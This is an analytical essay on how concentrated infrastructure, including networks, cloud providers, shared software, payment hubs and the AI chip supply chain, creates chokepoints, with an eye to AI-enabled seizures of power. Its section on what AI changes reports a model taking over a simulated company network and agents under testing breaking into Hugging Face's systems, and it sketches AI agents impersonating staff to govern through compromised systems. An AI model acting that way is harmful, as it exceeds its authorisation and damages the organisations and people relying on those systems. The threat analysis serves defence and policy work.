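Mubarak fell within days of his shutdown, whereas the Iranian government survived. The blackout alone can't explain this, since security forces also suppressed the protests violently, and human rights activists believe the blackout was partly meant to hide the crackdown. When access returned, connectivity recovered to 86% of its earlier level, but traffic to only about 40%. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that in June users found Instagram and TikTok hard to reach even through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise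 where traffic is going. *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026), published by an outlet hostile to the government, describes access as still restricted and more expensive in December.

Shutting down a country's internet takes so few people that AI would hardly make it easier. Spending months deciding who may read what takes much more work, and AI could replace a large staff of censors there.

### Satellites and a new owner

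Satellite internet lets users avoid the national gateway. A Starlink dish sends its signal to one of several thousand satellites owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and the satellite can pass it to a ground station in another country. Iran's government jammed the signal and confiscated dishes in 2026, but a government can't stop the service by ordering domestic internet providers to shut down.

Ukraine has relied on Starlink more than any other country. Two days after Russia's invasion in February 2022, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov asked Musk for help on Twitter. Musk switched on the service the same day, and the first dishes arrived two days later. Ukrainian units soon used them to direct artillery and drones in places where Russian attacks had destroyed the cables and phone masts.

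Later that year, Musk refused a request to extend coverage to Sevastopol in Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage over parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022, but SpaceX disputed the report. In the Sevastopol case, which Musk confirmed, one businessman decided where an army at war could communicate, and no Ukrainian institution could overrule him.

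The same power has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 SpaceX agreed to block every dish in the country that Ukraine had not registered, and Russian units using smuggled dishes lost their connections.

Whether Starlink adds safety depends on what other connections its users have. An office in Kyiv with a cable connection and a Starlink dish goes offline only if both services fail, and different companies own them. A military unit at the front with no cable relies on Starlink alone, so control of its connection has only moved from a national provider to a foreign company. In July 2025 a fault in SpaceX's internal software stopped Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the whole Ukrainian front. Starlink's thousands of satellites did not prevent this, because they all depended on the same software. A second supplier would help, but the European company Eutelsat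 has only about 650 satellites in low orbit.

### Concentrated services on open protocols

Anyone can build a website or run a mail server without permission, yet a few companies carry most of the world's email and host most of its online services. The engineer Nottingham explained how this happened in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023). The text was published as RFC 9518, in the series internet engineers use to publish their standards, but it gives only his own views.

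He calls a function centralised if one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" its operation or use. Baran was concerned instead with single points of failure, which engineers can deal with by adding more machines. Adding machines doesn't make a function less centralised in this sense if the same owner controls them all.

Email is an open system that has become concentrated without any change in its basic rules. Anyone may run a server that exchanges mail with all the others. But as junk mail increased, running one required complicated filters and constant attention, so most organisations handed the job to a specialist. The specialists grew so large that their filters affected everyone who sent mail. If a big provider decides that mail from a small server is junk, the small operator can no longer reach many recipients and has hardly anyone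 to complain to. Its customers then have a reason to move to the big provider, much as new nodes in the model of Albert and colleagues tend to link to nodes that already have many links.

XMPP, an open chat protocol, lets users of different services message one another, but only if both operators agree. Many of the largest operators did not allow this.

Cloud computing has concentrated too: Amazon, Microsoft and Google now have more than 60% of the market. Nottingham points out that a cloud company has many machines and backups, but usually one codebase, a limited choice of hardware and one central control system. Three failures in the autumn of 2025 followed this pattern.

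- **Amazon, 20 October.** Two copies of a program were updating the internet address of an important database service in Virginia. A delayed copy restored an old entry, and the other then deleted that entry as out of date, which left the service with no address. Other Amazon services that depended on the database failed in turn, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and several British banks were among those affected.
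- **Microsoft, 29 October.** A faulty change of settings disrupted the system that directs traffic to Microsoft's cloud customers. The disruption lasted about eight hours.
- **Cloudflare, 18 November.** Cloudflare stands between about a fifth of all websites and their visitors, to speed up delivery and block attacks. A change to a database doubled the size of a file that its machines use to recognise automated visitors. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the software that read it crashed around the world. X and ChatGPT stopped working for many users for about three hours.

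None of these failures was deliberate, and all were over within a day. They show how many services depend on one company, which could also stop them on purpose. Amazon used this power in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, when it stopped hosting the social network Parler because of violent posts. Parler was offline for about five weeks until it found another host.

Parler's return supports Nottingham's view that the most important factor is how easily users can switch providers or use two at once. A small website can move in days, but Signal would find it much harder. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, said after the October outage that only a handful of companies run infrastructure on the scale Signal needs. An AI coup that depended on silencing opponents might therefore need cooperation from three or four cloud companies, or from the government that can give them all orders.

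### What standards can and cannot prevent

Encryption is the clearest case of technical standards limiting the power of intermediaries. Early web traffic was unencrypted, so any company that carried it could read or alter a page without either end knowing. HTTPS, the encrypted form that almost all websites now use, limits these companies to basic information about where the traffic is going. It also makes it harder to block one person's messages without blocking everyone else's, but intermediaries can still block everything. Amazon can't read the Signal messages that pass through its machines, but its October fault still stopped many of them from arriving.

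Standards can also make it easier for users to leave a platform. Nottingham recommends precise specifications that several companies can implement, and common formats for whatever ties users to a platform, such as their contact lists. He advises against refusing to standardise a protocol just because it might allow centralisation, since almost all existing protocols do, including those the web runs on.

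Governments can make a company adopt a standard that would help its customers leave, but engineers cannot. The European Union's Digital Markets Act obliges the largest messaging services to let smaller ones connect to them, and in November 2025 WhatsApp announced its first two partners, the little-known services BirdyChat and Haiket. A legal duty can give rivals access to a large service's users, but most people will stay on the service their friends use.

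No standard could have helped the Egyptians in 2011, because BGP worked as designed when the providers withdrew their routes. People's protection against their own government depends on who owns the cables, how many companies hold licences, and whether courts will support a company that refuses an order.

Some functions need a centre. Two organisations can't both own the same web address, so somebody must keep the master list of names at the top of the system. That job belongs to ICANN, a non-profit body in which governments, companies, engineers and users all have a say. Nottingham considers this kind of governance suitable only for narrow tasks, and warns that the interests it is meant to restrain can capture it. ICANN nevertheless held firm in one hard case in February 2022, when Fedorov, who had just obtained Starlink from Musk with a single message, asked it to remove Russia's .ru addresses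 from the internet. ICANN refused, replying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had no authority to impose sanctions.

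## Shared software: how fast one attacker can reach many systems

The cloud failures of 2025 started on machines that Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare owned. Computers with thousands of different owners can also fail together if they run the same software. An attacker who finds a flaw in that software does not need a separate way into each computer.

### The monoculture argument

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and were therefore vulnerable to the same attacks at the same time. An attacker who wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, could assume that almost every machine it reached had the flaw it exploited.

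The usual defence against failure is redundancy, such as a second server that takes over when the first breaks. Geer and colleagues pointed out that this works for random faults but not for worms, because the spare server has the same flaw. Against worms they recommended a mixture of systems, with no operating system running on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. They saw little use in splitting Microsoft into two companies, since that would create two monopolies and leave computers just as uniform. They preferred requiring Microsoft to publish the specifications rivals needed, so that customers could switch without losing access to their documents.

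ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) objected that Apache ran more websites than Microsoft's server software, yet had not suffered comparable worms. On this view, Microsoft's problem was careless programming rather than market share. Both probably matter, because a worm needs a flaw to get in and can spread further when more systems run the flawed software.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) criticised a report he had helped to write. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings, and he thought this was why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also argued that running two systems takes more expertise, and that one system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less skilled staff. Two systems also give little variety, and an attacker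 can choose the weaker one.

How much this last objection matters depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a firm uses two systems, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each. His chance of getting into at least one is 19%, almost twice the chance against a single system, but his chance of getting into both is only 1%. Diversity therefore protects better against someone who wants to control the whole firm, and so needs both systems, than against a thief who may need only one.

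*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) models attacks on networks and concludes that more software diversity can improve security as long as there are some vulnerabilities the attacker cannot exploit. Real systems seem to differ enough for diversity to help. An analysis of 2,270 vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems, described in *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013), found large potential gains from combining different systems.

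### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a worm disguised as ransomware. Ransomware locks a victim's files and unlocks them for a payment, but NotPetya kept no record of the codes needed to unlock them. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) reports that the attackers had planted a hidden entrance in M.E.Doc, a program that firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes. This gave them access to most companies operating in the country, including the local offices of multinationals.

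From there the worm spread without human help. It exploited a flaw in Windows using a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. It also collected administrators' passwords from the machines it infected, which let it into computers whose owners had already installed the fix.

The Danish shipping company Maersk had installed the patch, but an administrator had logged on to its M.E.Doc server the day before the attack, and NotPetya stole credentials there that gave it access to the rest of the network. Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, says in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* that the worm infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers in seven minutes and stopped only because it ran out of targets. Maersk needed six to eight hours to shut its network down. Banks guesses that the attack would have affected only 400 to 500 machines if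 nobody had held permanent administrator rights.

The total number of infected machines is uncertain. Microsoft (2017) saw more than 12,500 in Ukraine and further infections in 64 other countries. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* puts the company's worldwide count at fewer than 20,000, but that count must be incomplete, because Maersk alone reported about three times as many.

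Several things limited the damage:

- **The worm's design.** Infected computers restarted after a short time, which stopped them from infecting others. Microsoft thought the attackers intended this, Channel Post MEA reported.
- **Separate networks.** The advertising group WPP lost about $15 million, compared with $670 million at the drug company Merck, partly because WPP had never fully integrated its systems. Microsoft found an infected device in Ukraine and cut the whole country off from its own network, a decision its security chief says he had seconds to make (ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*).
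- **Different systems.** Maersk's Linux servers, mainframes and storage escaped infection, so its backups survived.
- **Luck.** A power cut in Lagos had disconnected one copy of the directory that records who may use which Maersk computer. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, Banks estimates that this copy, which a company jet collected, saved up to four weeks. Other accounts place the server in Ghana.

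After the NotPetya attack, Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Its staff worked by hand in the meantime, and the company lost only 20% of its usual volume. Maersk was open about the attack, which helped because port authorities knew what had happened and let containers through without the normal customs clearance for four weeks. But many customers of infected firms could not work around the disruption. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the infected firms themselves, and that the losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers.

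### CrowdStrike, 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system so that it can stop attacks early, but an error there can crash the whole computer. The file caused Falcon to try to read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices. Every computer received the file directly from CrowdStrike, whereas NotPetya had spread from one computer to another. The customers had different owners, but in Baran's terms the update system was a centralised network with CrowdStrike as its hub.

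Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected less than 1% of Windows machines, but many of these belonged to organisations that run critical services. The 50% cap that Geer and colleagues proposed would have spared some of these computers, since the file affected only Windows. But a regulator looking for products with a large market share could easily have overlooked CrowdStrike.

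Computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes never received the file. Repairing the others took much longer than the damage had, because staff generally had to fix each machine by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later. Engelsberg Ideas' *Infrastructure power* puts the losses at more than $5 billion.

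If CrowdStrike had released the file to 1% of these machines and waited an hour, the file would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The company introduced staged releases afterwards. Staged releases protect well against accidents but less well against sabotage, because an attacker who controls an update can make it do nothing until everybody has installed it.

### When an infection keeps spreading

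Geer compared computers to a herd in a 2004 article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals. If enough animals in a herd are immune, a disease dies out before it reaches the rest. The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed in 2001 that the number that must be immune in a network depends on the links between its members.

In their model, an infected machine passes the infection along each of its links at a constant rate, and somebody repairs infected machines at another constant rate. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the spreading rate. If it takes ten days on average to infect a given neighbour and one day to repair a machine, the spreading rate is 0.1. An infection keeps going only if this figure is higher than the threshold:

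threshold = mean number of links ÷ mean squared number of links

If every machine has 4 links, the threshold is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. An infection with a spreading rate of 0.1 dies out.

Suppose that 99% of the machines have 3 links and 1% have 103. The mean is still 4, but the mean square is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 10,609, or 115. The threshold falls to 4 ÷ 115, about 0.035, and the same infection spreads. Squaring the number of links gives hubs so much weight because a hub is both more likely to catch the infection and able to pass it to many others.

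| Network | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Every machine has 4 links | 0.25 |
| Every machine has 3 links | 0.33 |
| 1% are hubs with 103 links, the rest have 3 | 0.035 |
| The same, with a random half of the machines secured | 0.07 |
| The same, with only the hubs secured | 0.40 |

Securing the hubs, which make up one machine in a hundred, raises the threshold more than elevenfold, while securing half of all machines at random only doubles it. The 50% cap on operating systems would have about the same effect as securing a random half, since a worm written for one system cannot infect the other. An infection with a spreading rate of 0.1 would therefore still spread in the network with hubs, so Geer and colleagues overstate the cap's effect when they claim it would remove the monoculture risk.

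Removing links raises the threshold, as the first two rows show. It can also limit how far an infection spreads. If a network is divided into ten equal parts with no links between them, one infection can reach at most a tenth of the machines. But this only works if the parts don't share an administrator. Maersk's stolen credentials acted as a hub connecting 62,000 machines, although a network diagram would not have shown those connections.

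The model assumes a very large network with links placed at random, an equal chance of infection along every link, and machines that can be infected again after repair. If repair protects them permanently, the first threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.33, while the threshold for the network with hubs rises only from 0.035 to 0.036. Company networks aren't random, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not its size in a real firm.

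The threshold is of little use against a very fast worm. If every machine has at least one link, the threshold cannot exceed 1, because the square of a whole number is never smaller than the number itself. A worm that infects a neighbour within a minute when repairs take an hour has a spreading rate of 60. Nothing in the table would stop it from spreading among the machines that remain vulnerable and connected. Defenders therefore have to separate networks and secure hubs before the attack, or let software disconnect infected machines within seconds. Maersk now uses such software, and Banks credits it with confining a later infection to one employee's computer in Russia.

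### What AI changes

NotPetya could spread only by methods its developers had chosen in advance. An AI agent could instead examine each network it entered and work out how to proceed, as a skilled human intruder does. The differences in firewalls and settings that Schneier's argument depends on would then give less protection.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured part of this ability. It built a simulated company network and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in three of ten attempts.

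However, nobody was defending the simulated network, it lacked protective tools that real companies often have, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start. The result shows that a model can take over a weakly defended company network without human guidance, but not how often it would succeed against an alert security team.

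AI has now attacked real systems as well as simulated ones. Agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

AI could also weaken the protection that diversity gives. Suppose a firm runs four different operating systems and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding a way into each. The attacker's chance of getting into all four is 0.01%. If a better AI model raises each chance to 60%, the chance of getting into all four rises to about 13%. This can happen even if the systems share no code, because the model makes the attacker better at attacking all of them.

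Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first and repair them. In 2017 Microsoft's automated defences already recognised Bad Rabbit, another ransomware worm, 14 minutes after first encountering it, according to Microsoft's *A worthy upgrade*. NotPetya, however, had spread through Maersk in half that time. Owners must also install the repairs. Geer and colleagues noted that a repair had existed for six months when the Slammer worm struck in 2003, and that operators of critical systems often delay updates because an untested one might stop their machines. AI can write a repair in minutes, but this doesn't make a hospital more willing to install it the same day.

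The balance therefore depends heavily on who gets the best models first. If defenders get them several months before attackers do, they can fix many flaws in advance. If one group has exclusive access, it can collect flaws in many products and exploit them all on the same day, so its victims will have had no smaller attacks to learn from.

### What protection costs

Three years after *CyberInsecurity*, most companies had changed little. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reported that they expected diversification to cost more than it saved. They had some reason to expect this, because a company with two operating systems must test and install two sets of updates, and its staff must know both systems well. If it falls behind on either system, it may have added a weak point rather than a safeguard.

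After the CrowdStrike outage, Ethan Zuckerman argued in Prospect that systems critical to society should be redundant and independent of one another. That seems a better aim than diverse software everywhere. A bank should be able to make payments if all its Windows machines fail, but it doesn't need two kinds of laptop in every branch. The second payment system can be small, which limits its cost, and a few specialists can maintain it.

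Separate networks slow down ordinary work. Sales staff can't see stock figures from the factory unless somebody maintains a connection, and each connection is a possible route for an intruder. Updates also take longer to reach a closed network, so its machines may still have flaws that have already been fixed on connected ones. Restricting administrator accounts probably gives the most protection for the disruption it causes. Under such restrictions, Maersk's staff would have had to request temporary rights for each task, which takes minutes, and Banks guesses this would have prevented more than 99% of the infections.

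Offline fallbacks have different drawbacks. Staff have to practise procedures they hope never to use, and a backup left disconnected for a week is a week out of date. But the protection fallbacks offer doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. An AI that can break into every operating system still can't alter a disk in a locked cupboard or prevent a port worker from writing container numbers on paper. If AI makes intrusions much easier, fallbacks should therefore lose less of their value than diversity does.

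Most companies will underinvest in all of these measures because they bear only part of the loss. NotPetya cost the customers of the infected firms four times as much as it cost the firms themselves. A government that wants essential services to survive an attack would have to require fallbacks or pay for them.

### Disabling systems and governing through them

The NotPetya worm disabled Maersk's computers in seven minutes, but the attackers could not use them to run a shipping line, because an attacker who destroys a network can't direct anything through it afterwards. By the end of the morning, only eight of the 3,492 computers in Maersk's Copenhagen office still worked. The worm also infected machines in Russia, which had released it. The historian Mary Bridges writes in Engelsberg Ideas that using power over a network requires a place inside it, which makes the controller dependent on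 it too.

An attacker who wants to govern through other people's computers needs those computers to keep working. He has to understand what thousands of different systems do, give them instructions that produce the results he wants, and keep his access when the owners try to remove him. If he works secretly, he must also avoid instructions unusual enough to attract attention.

Attackers can reach far more systems than they use. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid a backdoor in an update to network-management software from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. According to the White House, the intruders went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of the organisations they could have entered. They were spying and had little interest in most of the others, but each further intrusion would also have required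 skilled people and increased the risk of discovery. They remained undetected for months because their victims' computers kept working normally.

AI could remove an attacker's shortage of skilled people. Thousands of AI agents could study 18,000 organisations at once, learn which official approves which payment, and imitate the messages that staff expect. This would be slower than a destructive worm but more useful to somebody who wants to rule.

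Employees would still have to act on the false instructions, and they could stop once they knew where the instructions came from. Maersk's staff kept most of its cargo moving without computers because they knew the work and could telephone the ports. A company that had replaced such staff with software would have nobody to notice an odd order or do the work by hand. An intruder who controlled the software would also control the company's work.

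## Dollar payments and AI chips: control through chokepoints

A government that can give orders to the company at the centre of a network can exploit the network without breaking into it. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call this weaponised interdependence. Payments, data and goods tend to pass through a few hubs because firms join the networks that most other firms already use. Businesses build the hubs to save money, and the states with authority over them can later use them against other states.

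A state can read what passes through a hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. A state can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require legal or physical power over the hub and institutions that can use that power, such as a sanctions office that can give banks orders.

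Much of the world's internet data passed through American companies, and the National Security Agency collected it on a huge scale. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, called this "a home game for us". But no American office had the legal tools to make those companies cut off a foreign country, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests anyway.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the result of closing a chokepoint as a bargaining advantage, which is much less than command. Like the makers of the NotPetya worm, who could disable companies but not run them, a state that closes a chokepoint can do damage without gaining control. It can only offer to reopen the chokepoint in exchange for concessions.

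### Messages through Brussels, money through New York

In the early 1970s banks sent payment instructions abroad by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own electronic system and hoped to sell it to other banks. Its competitors did not want to depend on a rival, so a group of American and European banks founded a cooperative, SWIFT, near Brussels in 1973. By 2016 SWIFT had itself become a hub, used by some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

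SWIFT carries payment instructions but doesn't move money. When a Turkish bank wants to pay an Indian bank in dollars, each has a dollar account at a large bank in New York, called its correspondent bank. The Turkish bank sends a SWIFT message to its correspondent, which deducts the sum and passes it to the Indian bank's correspondent through an American clearing system. If the Turkish bank lost access to SWIFT, it could still send instructions by email or telex, though slowly and with a higher risk of fraud. Without its New York account, it would have no direct way to pay in dollars.

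American law also reaches firms in other countries through the New York banks. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion in penalties for handling dollar payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

Governments wanted SWIFT's records long before anyone thought of cutting banks off from the network. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access, and SWIFT refused. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT to hand over records. SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia, and it supplied records in secret for years. European politicians protested when they found out, but their governments mostly accepted the programme because the United States shared what it learned.

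### Iran, 2012 and 2018

On 30 January 2012 a private American campaign group wrote to SWIFT and accused it of helping Iran to finance a nuclear weapons programme. Three days later a US Senate committee backed sanctions against SWIFT. In March the European Union banned financial messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and on 15 March, about six weeks after the letter, SWIFT announced that it would disconnect them.

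Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. Losing access to SWIFT explains only part of this drop, because the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened banks that handled payments for it. But Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, made ending the SWIFT ban a top priority in the nuclear talks, and the 2015 agreement restored Iranian banks' access.

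Farrell and Newman doubt that the European Union would have acted in 2012 without American pressure, and think the United States would have struggled against united European opposition. Control over SWIFT therefore seemed to be shared, but the events of 2018 suggest that the United States needed less European help than they thought, because it could pressure SWIFT directly. When President Trump left the nuclear agreement, European governments wanted Iranian banks to stay connected to SWIFT. The United States threatened SWIFT with sanctions, and SWIFT removed the main Iranian banks, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

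Britain, France and Germany then founded INSTEX, a company meant to settle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. European firms that also did business in the United States would not risk using it. Iran did better by finding buyers who had less to fear from American penalties. By 2024 it was again exporting roughly 1.5 million barrels of oil a day, nearly all of it to China.

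### Russia, 2022

Russia was a larger target and had been preparing for eight years. After Western politicians threatened in 2014 to exclude it from SWIFT, its central bank began developing its own messaging system, SPFS. China had started work on a payment system, CIPS, after the Iranian ban of 2012. IESE Insight describes both systems as collateral damage from the use of SWIFT for sanctions.

On 26 and 27 February 2022, within three days of the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments announced that they would bar some Russian banks from SWIFT. The EU named seven banks in March, including VTB, Russia's second largest, and in May it announced the removal of Sberbank, the largest, according to Global Finance. Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

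The rouble lost around 40% of its value within two weeks but recovered by the summer. Many forecasters had expected the economy to shrink by about 10% that year, but it shrank by less than 3% and grew again in 2023. European countries still wanted Russian gas, so they kept the bank that received most of the payments connected, which left a large gap in the sanctions. Russia's result is therefore a poor guide to the effects of complete exclusion.

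The new messaging systems helped Russia less than it had hoped. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from their dollar accounts if they financed Russia's arms industry, and many Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments. They could have exchanged messages with Russia through SPFS or CIPS, but they did not want to lose access to dollar payments through New York, a control point that the new systems did not replace.

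### The links of the AI supply chain

Making and deploying an AI chip takes six main steps, and a few firms dominate most of them. The shares below are rounded industry estimates for 2025.

| Link | Main firms | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography, which prints circuits on silicon | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the finest circuits |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung, Intel | TSMC has about 70% of contract chipmaking and about 90% of the most advanced chips |
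| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all of the market; SK Hynix alone has about half or more |
| Chip design | Nvidia (US); Google, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia has roughly 80% of AI chip sales |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | More than 60% of the general cloud market |
| Electricity | Local utilities; GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi for large gas turbines | No dominant supplier of power, but long waits for equipment |

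A frontier data centre depends on all six links in the chain, so closing any one of them is enough to stop a rival from building one. No country, including the United States, controls every step on its own territory, so more actors can block a data centre than can build one alone.

The finished data centres are more concentrated than the list of firms suggests. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that about 75% of the world's advanced AI computing power is in the United States, 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total. The large AI data centres that companies have publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI site in operation.

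Where companies build new data centers depends largely on electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and found that in the United States, a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, more than if the price of electricity doubled. They estimate that getting from approval to first operation took about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates before the war with Iran, and takes about 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Buyers in North America wait more than two years for large transformers, and GE Vernova has sold all the gas turbines it can build through 2028.

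Electricity is harder to use against another country than chips, because wind, gas, sunlight and uranium come from many places. Farrell and Newman say the same of oil, whose world market has too many sellers for a single point of control. China also generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, enough to run every chip it could plausibly make.

### American export controls since 2022

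Most of these chips are made outside the United States, but under its foreign direct product rule, American export law can cover a chip made abroad if the manufacturer used American software or machines. Every advanced factory uses some. ASML is a Dutch company, but the light source in its best machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego. The US government can block several links in the supply chain with a single regulation, even though they belong to firms in different countries.

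Washington has changed its rules repeatedly since it first used this power against Chinese AI as a whole.

- **October 2022.** The US government banned the export to China of Nvidia's best chips and of advanced chipmaking equipment. The ban covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with one another at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered China a version that ran at 400.
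- **October 2023.** New rules dropped the test of connection speed and measured processing power instead. Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 to comply.
- **December 2024.** Washington added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment.
- **2025.** The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again in the summer. In December the president said Nvidia could also sell the far more powerful H200.
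- **November 2026.** A new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and makes data centres check their customers more strictly, dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports.

Each H200 bound for China had to travel from TSMC's factory through the United States, where officials inspected it and collected a 25% duty. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that officials hoped access to older chips would slow China's efforts to make its own, while newer generations stayed out of reach. The arrangement lasted less than a year. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

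### Whether China can replace the chips

Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so they print fine circuits by exposing the silicon several times with older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Chinese production of AI chips was 1–4% of the American level in 2025 and expect it to be 1–2% in 2026. This percentage can fall even if China's output grows, because American companies are expanding faster.

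China nevertheless has far more computing power than this output could have supplied. It has 14% of the world's AI computing power, about a fifth of the American amount. Installed chips accumulate over several years, so the two ratios measure different things, but the gap suggests that China still relies largely on foreign chips. It bought some before the bans and some legally afterwards.

Others are smuggled in. dpa-AFX describes a case in which American prosecutors say smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies, to hide from inspectors that the real ones had gone to China. Chinese firms also rent computing power in countries such as Malaysia, a practice that the November 2026 rule tries to restrict.

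For the same reason, good Chinese AI models are weak evidence that Chinese chips have caught up. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical traces in leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If this is right, the controls have failed to keep some banned chips from Chinese developers, and the quality of these models reveals little about what Huawei's chips can do.

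Beijing withheld approval for large imports of the H200, and about 600,000 of the chips were stuck in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). China seems willing to accept less computing power now in order to guarantee a market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers, although it may also have been bargaining for better chips.

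The controls have limited China's computing power so far. It is much less clear whether they will leave China weaker in ten years, because they have also given it a strong reason to build every part of the chip supply chain itself. Farrell and Newman anticipated this when the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and Beijing began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. China had accepted that dependence while foreign suppliers were cheap and reliable.

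### Rare earths and mutual restraint

China also has chokepoints. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). These metals go into the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles. The ores exist elsewhere, but refining them is polluting, and Chinese refineries were cheaper. China's share of gallium, which is used in power electronics and radar, was 99%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

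China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a day after the new chip controls. In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks a shortage of magnets forced Ford to stop production at a Chicago factory. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports that in October China extended its claim of authority to goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Like the United States with its chip rule, China was applying its own law to products made in other countries. Trump responded by threatening a 100% duty on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software.

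Neither side carried out its threat. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, China suspended the new rules for a year. The United States delayed a rule that would have extended its own controls to foreign subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies, as the law firm Clark Hill explains in *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). In November 2026 China extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

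The risk of retaliation might deter each side from closing a chokepoint. Suppose closing one would gain a government 4 points, and retaliation would lose it 10. Closing it is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 40%. If the government has built up stocks and found other suppliers, so that retaliation would lose it only 5 points, closing the chokepoint is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 80%. Becoming less dependent therefore protects a country from other countries' chokepoints, but also gives it less reason to hold back from closing its own.

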